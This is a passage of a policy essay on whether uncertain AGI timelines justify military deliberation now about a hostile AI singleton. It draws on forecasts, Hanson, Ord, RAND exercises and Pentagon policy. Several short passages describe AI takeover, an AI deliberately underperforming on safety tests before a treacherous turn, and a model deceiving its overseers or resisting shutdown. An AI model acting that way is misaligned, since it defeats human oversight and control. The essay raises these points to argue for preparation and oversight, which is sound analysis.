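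Armstrong and Sotala argued that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning work that mostly needs time and money, but bad at predicting insight. Their example was that nobody can predict when famous unsolved problems will be solved. If human-level AI still needs an insight, as LeCun thinks, its date may be just as hard to predict, and it could arrive earlier or later than forecast.

Todd has argued for years that AGI could come soon, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. A 2022 forecasting tournament avoids that problem because the organisers fixed the questions in advance. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. For the results that AI later achieved on four tests,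 superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent and specialists 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

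### Where forecasters expected too much

People who follow AI closely and expect it to advance fast have been better at forecasting AI test scores, at least over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62 per cent, result 82) and too high on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (forecast 88, result 81). AI 2027 was also too high on SWE-Bench, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, predicting 85 per cent by mid-2025, when the best system scored 74.5.

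The same 421 people were much worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, about half the real figure. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

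Company leaders' forecasts tend to be too early, as Dario Amodei's was about programming. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. When the forecast came due, Redwood Research judged it "probably false in a straightforward sense" and criticised Amodei for calling it "absolutely true" anyway. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) was less critical, and faulted him only for putting it too glibly. In May 2026, eight months after the six-month deadline, Anthropic put the share of its own new code written by Claude at 80 per cent. Amodei's forecast was too early, but dismissing it as salesmanship would have been further from the truth.

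Errors also vary by type of task. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, experts expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and it still couldn't when the article came out. A planner worried about hacking or persuasion should probably give more weight to the software error than to the laundry error.

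### Does the skill carry over?

None of this directly tests a current forecast of superintelligence or of an AI takeover. Good's predicted dates were wrong, but he was writing when computers could barely play draughts, so his failure is weak evidence about people who now extrapolate from years of data. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that older long-range forecasts were often too vague to score, and "decades if not centuries away" is too vague as well.

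People who forecast short-term questions well may not be good at forecasting when an AI could take control. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards it.

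Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Extending the trend may work as well as asking an expert when the question is about a test score one or two years away, but a takeover has no past scores to extend. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers still need to learn how much that success declines on less ordinary ones.

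The first real test of the current short forecasts will come at the end of 2027. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then, roughly as Lifland and colleagues do, and a sceptic gives it 5 per cent. If it arrives, the result favours the first forecaster by ten to one. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by less than two to one, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the first forecaster gave it 50 per cent. That outcome should therefore move opinion only a little towards later dates.

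## Does an uncertain date weaken the case for military deliberation now?

An uncertain date weakens the case for expensive preparations against a hostile AI singleton much more than it weakens the case for thinking about one. A handful of officers can study the problem for a year at little cost, and that may be worthwhile even if superintelligence is probably many decades away. A large programme of new equipment or new commands would be justified only if superintelligence were expected soon, or if there were better grounds for expecting it to be hostile.

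### Zweibelson's four reasons

In 2023 Zweibelson wanted officers to debate singletons although he thought they were decades or centuries away. He began by pointing out that armed forces' strategic plans and procurement cycles often reach less than ten years ahead, and he complained that officers dismiss anything later as abstract or irrelevant. Budgets and elections shorten their view further. This is a fair description of a bias, but it doesn't show that looking further ahead would be worthwhile, since most problems thirty years away can wait.

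He also thought that military ideas change slowly. His examples suggested that new concepts take longer than new equipment, though he never said so outright. Tanks first went into battle in 1916, yet in 1939, a month before German tanks entered Poland, the US Army was still arguing for horse cavalry, even against armour. He also quoted a 1993 memo by the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall, who thought that a lead in ideas about how to fight could be "far more enduring" than a lead in technology, and that designing the right weapons might depend on having those ideas first.

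The cavalry story supports the argument less than it seems to. The Army underrated tanks when they already existed and its officers could inspect them. Failing to imagine a machine that nobody has built is a different mistake, if it is a mistake at all. This was a real weakness in the argument in 2023. It is a smaller one in 2026, because today's AI agents are at least crude forerunners of a superintelligent AI.

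Zweibelson's third reason was that America's adversaries are "most likely" thinking about these things too, though he gives no source. In his companion article, he adds that if one side doesn't develop a new AI system, its competitors surely will. Rivalry is a good reason to study how another country might use very advanced AI, but a poor reason to study a singleton that nobody controls. Every government would lose to such a singleton, so an American officer should welcome Chinese officers' concern about it.

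Finally, he wanted the military to have "some baseline for thought and potential action" before the event. This is the most persuasive of the four reasons, because an institution that has never discussed the subject would spend the first weeks of a crisis agreeing on basic terms. It is also a modest claim, since it justifies study and debate but not purchases.

Zweibelson also doubts that anyone could contain a superintelligence and writes that human efforts against it "might be a waste of time", which is hard to reconcile with the points above. If he is right, deliberation can help only before a superintelligence exists or before anyone gives it power. Officers would gain little from planning how to fight a singleton, but they might gain a lot by deciding what never to hand over to one.

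His first reason also now supports the opposite conclusion, given the dates he gave in 2026. He now expects AGI within ten years, which is roughly as far ahead as military planners look. The danger therefore falls within the procurement cycle, but procurement may be too slow to address it.

### Planning without agreed odds

Armed forces already prepare for events without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues at RAND give the examples of a war over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Planners pick scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and aren't adequately covered by existing preparations, then work out responses. The RAND team wants government agencies to plan for the early arrival of AGI in the same way, and adds that planning for an inconvenient scenario often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

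The comparison with a war over Taiwan supports exercises and discussion papers better than it supports a detailed war plan. Planners who disagree about the odds of that war still agree on roughly what it would be, because they know the island, the forces on each side and the main ways an invasion could go. Before they could plan for a singleton in similar detail, they would have to agree on what the event would be.

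People often go further and argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues compare the two cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, governments could face dangerous systems without safeguards, chaotic regulation and a loss of ground to better organised rivals. If it arrives in 2050 and preparation began in the 2020s, the apparent loss is small. Governments will have trained experts and learned to test AI systems earlier than they had to, but they will have benefited from both in the meantime.

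The harm from acting too early is easier to overlook because it is spread out and slow to appear. Money and staff devoted to a speculative danger aren't available for a present one. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and get in the way of using today's AI for defence, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged. The argument that acting too late is worse than acting too early also has no natural stopping point, because anyone can use it to defend one more precaution by pointing to a catastrophe.

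Their solution is to sort policies by how much each depends on the date:

| Measure | Does it depend on the date? | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Hardly | Now |
| Support for research, computing infrastructure and training | Hardly, and stopping and restarting is expensive | Continuously |
| Security measures against dangerous abilities | Partly | When a system shows the ability, planning for the earlier plausible dates |
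| Help for workers whom AI displaces | Heavily | When the effects appear, using machinery that already exists |
| Aggressive safety requirements in the near term | Heavily | Only if AGI is coming soon |

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) likewise recommend starting from "no-regret steps", although they suspect AI will take longer to reorder world politics than some enthusiasts claim. Most military deliberation about singletons belongs in the top row of the table. Officers who understand advanced AI will be useful even if no singleton ever appears, whereas new weapons or commands designed only for fighting one would not.

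### A test with numbers

Whether to start now depends partly on lead time, the time an institution needs to turn a decision into a working capability or doctrine. If the threat will arrive after the lead time has passed, the institution can afford to wait a little longer. If it will arrive sooner, every year of delay cuts into preparations that are already short of time. That suggests a simple test. Deliberate now if

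chance that the threat arrives within the lead time × harm that preparation would avert > cost of preparing

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the lead time is 15 years, long enough for a large equipment programme or for a major to become a general. A forecaster who expects slow progress gives superintelligence a 17 per cent chance of arriving in that time, the figure Laplace's rule gives for AGI. A forecaster who expects fast progress gives it 90 per cent. Both accept the earlier example's 12 per cent chance that a superintelligence leads to a hostile singleton.

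- Slow forecaster: 0.17 × 0.12 = about 2 per cent
- Fast forecaster: 0.90 × 0.12 = about 11 per cent

Suppose a measure would avert harm worth 100 times its cost if the threat came. Its expected benefit is about twice its cost for the slow forecaster and 11 times for the fast one, so both should adopt it. If it would avert harm worth only 10 times its cost, the expected benefit falls to about a fifth of its cost for the slow forecaster and 1.1 times for the fast one, so only the fast forecaster should adopt it, and by a small margin.

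Deliberation costs so little that it can easily reach the higher figure. Suppose that a hostile takeover would cost the United States $30 trillion, about a year of its economic output. That is surely far too low, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. A $3 million study, enough for about ten people for a year, is then worth 100 times its cost if it lowers the chance that the takeover succeeds by one in 100,000. A $300 billion programme would have to lower that chance by ten percentage points to be worth even ten times its cost. The two forecasters can therefore differ by decades and both approve the study, but they will probably disagree about the programme.

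They might disagree even more about what happens after superintelligence arrives. The next table uses the worried and sceptical forecasters from the earlier example. It shows how many times its cost a measure must be worth, if the threat comes, for the measure to break even.

| Chance that superintelligence leads to a hostile singleton | Slow forecaster | Fast forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (much more worried) | 11 | 2 |
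| 12% (the example above) | 48 | 9 |
| 0.5% (sceptical) | About 1,150 | About 220 |

Using the fast date instead of the slow one lowers the bar for spending by a factor of about five. The bar falls by a factor of about a hundred if the worried view replaces the sceptical view of the later steps, which are whether one system would dominate and whether it would turn on its makers. An officer deciding whether to spend heavily would therefore learn more from better estimates of those steps than from a better date. The sceptic would reject the measure worth 100 times its cost even if superintelligence were certain to come within 15 years.

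The test should also count only the harm that unfinished preparations would avert, because a threat that arrives within the lead time arrives before they are complete. This matters little for a study, which is useful within months. But a 15-year programme that does nothing until it is complete would avert no harm in the cases that the 90 per cent covers, so the fast forecaster should reject it too. A slow and expensive project designed only for this threat can therefore look bad to both forecasters, either because nobody is likely to need it soon or because it would come too late.

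### Why not wait?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that people should mostly wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, his main reasons were that people will know more about the problem later and that resources saved now will grow in the meantime. To show how early effort can go wrong, he imagined setting people to work in the year 1000 on nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy, when they wouldn't even have known what the words meant. He thought it made sense to build up a field of study only shortly before anyone needed it.

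His 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* applies the argument to control. People have usually learned to control a technology by seeing in detail how it works and where it fails, so he sees little point in designing controls for machines that nobody can describe. If an AI that runs an army might stop obeying its government, he says, governments already know about coups and usually prevent them. He doesn't see why losing an army to an AI should be much more worrying than losing it to a group of people.

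The comparison with coups supports preparation more than Hanson allows. Governments divide up command, control access to weapons and teach officers whom to obey without knowing who might plot against them or when. An AI may also be harder to deal with than a human plotter, because it could copy itself and wouldn't need sleep.

Hanson accepted that his argument would fail if an AI appeared suddenly, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence. People would then have to act before it arrived, and since they couldn't know when that would be, they would have to act immediately. He told AI Impacts that even if such an event were two centuries away on average, a half-per-cent chance each year would be "pretty high". The slow forecaster above gives superintelligence a 1 in 72 chance of arriving next year. But Hanson thought a sudden arrival unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small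 steps. He pointed out that even a plot of the best locomotive in each year is fairly smooth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply on LessWrong, identifies the likelihood of a sudden arrival as the main disagreement and criticises him for hardly mentioning it when he advised people to save their resources.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't fully support either side. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but nothing like a single leap, and Google DeepMind's recovery suggests that the leading companies are still close together. Both findings fit Hanson's picture of innovation, but his timescale of at least a century, perhaps several, looks much less plausible. Even steady progress can be too fast for an army to prepare for. Two years of steadily worsening signs would be very little warning for an institution with a 15-year lead time, though ample for a software company.

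Hanson's own rule now gives some support to starting early. He said that building a field in advance is "crazy" if people won't need it for ten or a thousand times as long as it takes to build. The expert panel's median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050, which is 24 years away and less than twice the 15-year lead time. Officers can also now study incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than reason about machines that nobody can describe.

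The same illustrative figures can be used to check Hanson's point about saving money. Suppose savings grow by 3 per cent a year after inflation. For the slow forecaster, the chance that a hostile singleton's arrival begins next year is 1/72 × 0.12, or about 0.17 per cent. If a measure works immediately and is worth 100 times its cost if the singleton arrives, a year's delay gives up expected protection worth 17 per cent of the cost to earn 3 per cent. If the measure is worth only 10 times its cost, the delay gives up 1.7 per cent to earn 3 per cent. On these figures, Hanson's point holds only for measures that are expensive relative to their benefit. Better information would add to the value of waiting in both cases, by an unknown amount.

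### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord took a position between Hanson's and Zweibelson's. He agreed that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

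But some kinds of work gain value from an early start:

- Changing course. The longer an organisation goes in the wrong direction, the more it wastes.
- Improving oneself. Someone who trains early has more years in which to use the training.
- Growth. Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause early on might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Long sequences. A builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and adding more workers doesn't remove the wait.

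He thought early work on growth or direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. He was least sure about long sequences, because his examples from business needed only a couple of years. Armed forces may need longer, since they have to agree on an idea, write it into doctrine, teach it and practise it, roughly in that order.

For an army, the early work would mean educating some officers, deciding which questions matter and finding outside experts on the technology. Planning how to defeat a particular AI would be specific research, and probably not worth starting yet. But Ord assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. If it is five years away, there is much less time for growth to produce results, and specific work becomes urgent sooner.

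In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) added an argument for concentrating on early dates even when they are unlikely. Only people working now can prepare for an AI that arrives in 2030, while many more people will have the chance to prepare for one that arrives in 2070. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work therefore helps more when the total is small, as it will be if the AI comes soon.

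He defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away, and compared the value of a little extra work on each:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = ratio of the chances × ratio of relevance × (total effort if later ÷ total effort if soon)

People have a better idea of what will help if the AI comes soon, and the ratio of relevance allows for this nearsightedness. Median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one. This was despite the researchers thinking an early arrival less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work in future, the estimates gave 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at a later arrival was about one and a half times as valuable.

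Cotton-Barratt called the models crude and thought the truth lay between them. Estimates of the inputs varied so much that using another person's could reverse the answer. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

The ratio of the chances has probably changed most since then. Even Laplace's rule, applied at the end of 2026, gives AGI a 22 per cent chance within 20 years and a 28 per cent chance in the following 50, a ratio of about 0.8. With the other medians unchanged, the two models now give about 12 and 2.4, and both favour preparing for an early arrival. Those medians are more than ten years old and concern AI safety research. But the armed forces have done much less of this work than AI researchers have, so the argument about small totals may apply even more strongly to them.

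### Stale plans, busy staff and tiny odds

Early military thinking about AI can go out of date quickly. Zweibelson's 2023 articles left out language models, so a war plan built on their picture of AI would have been useless by 2026. His questions about who decides, what a machine might want and whether anyone could contain it have lasted better, though a sceptic could answer that questions which suit any date are too general to be much use. As a sensible compromise, Sarma and colleagues suggest investing in people and institutions that can assess whatever appears, without committing to one technical design.

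A more immediate objection is that current wars need the staff. In *Whale Songs*, Zweibelson expected critics to say that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threats against Taiwan mattered more. He replied that they were missing the point, because this decade's AI weapons are "like babies or toddlers" beside what will probably follow. His reply explains why the later systems matter, but not why staff should be assigned to study them this year. The objection is stronger than he allowed, because the officers who understand AI best are probably the ones current operations can least spare. It would be a decisive reason not to move a thousand of them, but a fairly weak reason not to move ten.

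The hardest objection to answer is that a tiny chance of vast harm can justify anything. The $3 million study passed the test because it might lower the chance of disaster by one in 100,000. Nobody could measure such a small effect, and someone could claim the same effect for a study of almost any danger, including alien invasion. Raising the stakes from $30 trillion to the whole human future makes this problem worse, because even extremely small probabilities then outweigh every ordinary need.

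Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that the largest of these valuations contain three errors. People treat a measure that lowers the risk for one period as if it lowered the total risk over the whole future. They ignore other dangers, which might destroy whatever the measure saved. When they count future lives, they also neglect how populations grow and shrink. Thorstad finds that correcting these mistakes substantially lowers the value of preventing a catastrophe, perhaps by enough to threaten the argument for making it a priority.

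The case for military deliberation can still hold after that correction, because in the example the loss of one year of American output was enough to justify it. The weak point is the one-in-100,000 figure, which a larger estimate of the harm doesn't make more reliable. A better safeguard is to ask what decision a study could change. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that officials tend to ignore forecasts that give the likelihood of an event but not how a choice would affect it. A paper on which military systems should keep working without AI could change a contract. Zweibelson would also like officers to discuss what war would mean to a superintelligence, but a paper on that probably couldn't change one.

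Budgets can also be proportional to a scenario's probability. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson doesn't object to groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios, but he does object when one scenario takes up most of the attention people give to the long-term future. A military college that devoted one seminar in fifty to singletons would be well within that limit.

Deliberation can also embarrass the people who do it. Cotton-Barratt points out that if an event has a 1 per cent chance, the people who prepare for it will look foolish 99 times in 100, even when they were right to prepare. That pushes ambitious people away from the work, so institutions may do too little of it. Hanson told AI Impacts he feared that years of early warnings would lead the public to ignore a real one. An officer who hears in 2026 that AI will take control in 2027, for example, may have stopped listening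 by 2028. Both problems are reasons not to tie the subject to a year.

### When to look again

A staff that decides to wait needs a way to tell when to stop. Sarma and colleagues propose observable triggers for reassessment, such as an AI completing several-week software projects without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away.

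These triggers may be close. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads, which is not quite the same measure, rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. A committee that met once a year could have missed the entire rise. The RAND team says annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI is only a few years off, and recommends something closer to the constant monitoring that financial traders use.

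They are also wary of "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached hundreds of millions of users, but policy didn't change dramatically after any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and when a system crosses one, people argue about whether it matters. Requiring a staff to meet and reconsider at that point seems more realistic than requiring it to act.

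The same paper proposes tying security measures to demonstrated abilities and having government experts test systems before their release. This would work for an AI that shows what it can do, but one preparing a treacherous turn would have a reason to do badly on the tests. These triggers can therefore reveal that very capable AI is near, but they would be much less reliable at revealing that it is hostile. Because a warning might not come, some preparation has to happen without one.

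### Is it too late if the date is 2027?

If AI takes over AI research in 2027, most of what armed forces normally do to prepare will take too long. Sarma and colleagues accept this, noting that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. They say governments would then have to radically compress much of the recommended preparation, or events might overtake it entirely. They call this "an argument for urgency", which holds only if somebody can still do something useful in the time left.

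There may be more time than the date suggests. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 give only a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, and superintelligence would come later still. Suppose a study takes until the end of 2027 and has a 50 per cent chance of arriving too late to matter. Its value would halve from 100 times its cost to 50 times, which is still above the nine times needed to justify it on the fast forecaster's figures.

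The deadline that matters is the point at which people can no longer stop the system. In the AI 2027 scenario, and in Yampolskiy's, the machine becomes hard to stop partly because people keep giving it more to run. An armed force has some say over that. Within a few months and without buying anything, a small staff could:

- list the decisions that no AI may take alone;
- name the people who can disconnect a system, and say what would justify it;
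- find out which essential tasks the force can no longer do without AI;
- run an exercise in which the AI gives bad advice, or won't stop.

The exercise matters because a written rule may not work in practice. Zweibelson imagined a singleton that lets people believe they still control their own security after they have lost that control. Since the system's answers could be false, a force can test whether it still has control by switching the system off for a day, while the system is still too weak to prevent this, and seeing what stops working.

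## What are defence planners doing, and could it make the danger worse?

American defence planning for AGI has begun, but most of it is about China building AGI first, and little is about an AI that turns on its makers. Preparing to beat China could even make a hostile AI more likely, if it hurries both countries into building systems they can't control. Practising how to switch off one's own AI carries much less of that risk.

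### What Congress has asked for

Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, the US Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Rounds (2025) had proposed a forerunner in a Senate bill, under the name "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The new name is vaguer, but four of the committee's six duties still mention AGI. The committee must:

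- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and limiting the risks of AI more advanced than any that now exists;
- analyse forecasts of the technologies that could lead to AGI;
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including AGI;
- work out how advanced AI in the Pentagon's own networks would affect future commanders;
- draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, including people's ability to override it;
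- develop defences against adversaries who use it.

The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the second-ranking US military officer chair the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officer of each armed service. "Adversaries" here means adversaries of the United States. The part of the section on overriding an AI system comes closest to addressing the danger of a hostile AI, but it doesn't mention that a system might resist being overridden.

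The committee has to meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. It closes on 31 December 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during that year, so if they are right, the committee will close around the time the kind of AI it studies arrives.

It isn't clear that the committee has ever met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it existed, though the Pentagon doesn't have to announce it. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who will write something that satisfies the law and leave the difficult disagreements for later. The $3 million study in the earlier example, with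 ten people working for a year, would be a bigger effort than the committee's.

The same act requires the Pentagon to test the AI models it uses but, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, gives it until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are used only for research don't count as major. Yet an experimental system with a few dozen users could be the one that most needs testing.

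Members of Congress have mostly pressed for more attention to China. In a March letter, published by his office as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks suggested six topics for the committee, all concerning competition with China. On AI that rapidly improves itself, he asked whether it could give one side a lasting lead and how the United States would notice if China was close. By June, he was also urging agencies, when testing new models, to allow for AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

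In two amendments to the 2027 defence bill, offered in June, House members defined the problem differently. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to run wargames, write response plans and monitor China's progress. It would also teach every general and admiral about AGI, including the problem of controlling it, and consider whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a single, highly secure project. Foushee (2026), in another *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI.

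The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its version of the bill doesn't mention AGI in its section on AI. It calls for the Pentagon to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", but it also requires an assessment of whether AI is eroding the skills troops need in war. That assessment may do more to address the gradual dependence Yampolskiy describes than many projects with AGI in their names, because people can't easily take back a job they have forgotten how to do.

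### What the Pentagon says and does

In November the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and programmes haven't changed. President Trump has also named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Both names use the government's new term for ordinary AI, so neither is evidence of work on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

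The office's stated mission could still alarm a foreign government. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said in the announcement that the mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" (reproduced in Soldier Systems, 2026). An analyst in Beijing who took that literally would conclude that the American military was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and keep it for itself.

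The Pentagon's actual strategy gives that analyst more to worry about. In a memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a plan for military dominance in AI (Department of War, 2026). He called the change "a race", GovCIO reported in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system's goals match those its makers intended. If Hegseth meant the word in that sense, he was accepting some risk of a hostile singleton in exchange for speed.

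The White House has since asked for more control as well as more speed. In June, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models quickly and update its rules on autonomous weapons. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which concerns how the AI itself behaves, whoever the enemy is.

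The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A military can't have a supplier switching off its software during a war. But a developer that discovered its model had been deceiving everyone would also need permission to shut down the Pentagon's copy, so the Pentagon would need an officer with the authority to approve the shutdown within minutes.

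Few people are available to think about such cases. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Lack of concern doesn't seem to be the only reason, because dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more in a survey covered by *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department, but respondents had chosen to answer a survey about AI, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

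NATO, the Western military alliance, is also bringing AI into its headquarters. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO's version of the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders follow events and make decisions, became fully operational in August. Maven is a tool for fighting human opponents, not for preparing for AGI. One question Banks wanted the Pentagon's committee to answer was how China's leaders think about AGI, which suggests that American officials don't claim to know.

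### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Participants play senior American officials advising the president on a crisis, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Participants have to decide whether to believe either claim, and how to respond if they do.

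Many wanted the government to speed up American AI by investing money, relaxing energy rules or giving the companies access to sensitive and even classified data. They also wanted the government to get much better at judging what advanced AI could do. Beyond that, their advice depended on two beliefs:

- Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage over rivals wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures.
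- Participants who worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

Six runs can't show how a real government would behave, and the scenario steers participants towards a race by opening with news that China has started one. Those who wanted restraint had to raise the danger from the AI themselves. Another run could test how the same people would respond if the first report were that an American model had been sabotaging its own safety tests.

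RAND has since run games about other crises. In a later *Infinite Potential* report, Sytsma (2026) draws on 26 games in which advanced AI causes severe economic disruption. Participants considered what governments would need if economic stability, public trust in institutions and technical control of AI were all at risk of collapse.

### Riding it out, or keeping every option open

Two RAND strategies from 2026 are meant not to depend on one particular future. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) addresses the danger of an all-out race in which each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and permanent advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that nobody gains much by attacking. It doesn't aim to win the race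 or slow it down. The idea comes from developments that made the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War more stable.

The adversary in this strategy is mainly a rival state. Some of the work would also help against a hostile AI, since power grids and command networks that can survive a Chinese attack would be more likely to survive one by an AI. Another RAND paper argues that the ability to withstand and recover from AI-caused disruption becomes more important as the risks get worse. But if resilience means protecting and dispersing the data centres that run American AI, it will also make that AI harder to switch off.

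RAND published its "Freedom of Action" strategy in September. It has two aims, to secure an advantage for the United States over its rivals and to make sure that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence with some control over its own future, so it covers both kinds of adversary. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises seven strategies that RAND thinks the country might eventually need:

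| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead the development of AI and suppress everyone else's |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China, sharing computing power and monitoring one another |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, independent testing and incident reports, and get ready to recover from accidents |
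| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above agreed thresholds, with checks on compliance |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work, and prevent or if necessary destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of society | If everything else fails, build self-sufficient settlements that could survive AI-enabled threats |
| Acceleration | Let markets and rapid trial and error make AI safer |

Choosing between the strategies now would require knowing how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether anyone could suppress another country's programme. Because nobody knows these things, RAND recommends spending money now on what several strategies would need, including ways to see what the most advanced AI can do at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements,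 and emergency plans.

Of the five questions, only the one about how close the danger is depends much on dates. A government that knew the exact year superintelligence would arrive would still have to answer the other four.

Keeping options open is sensible, but some options interfere with others. Each step towards dominance makes China less likely to trust the United States as a partner in co-development. Delay can also rule options out, because a moratorium is possible only until somebody builds the system it is meant to prevent. A government that waits for certainty may end up choosing acceleration by default. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is already mostly pursuing acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

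### Deterrence by sabotage

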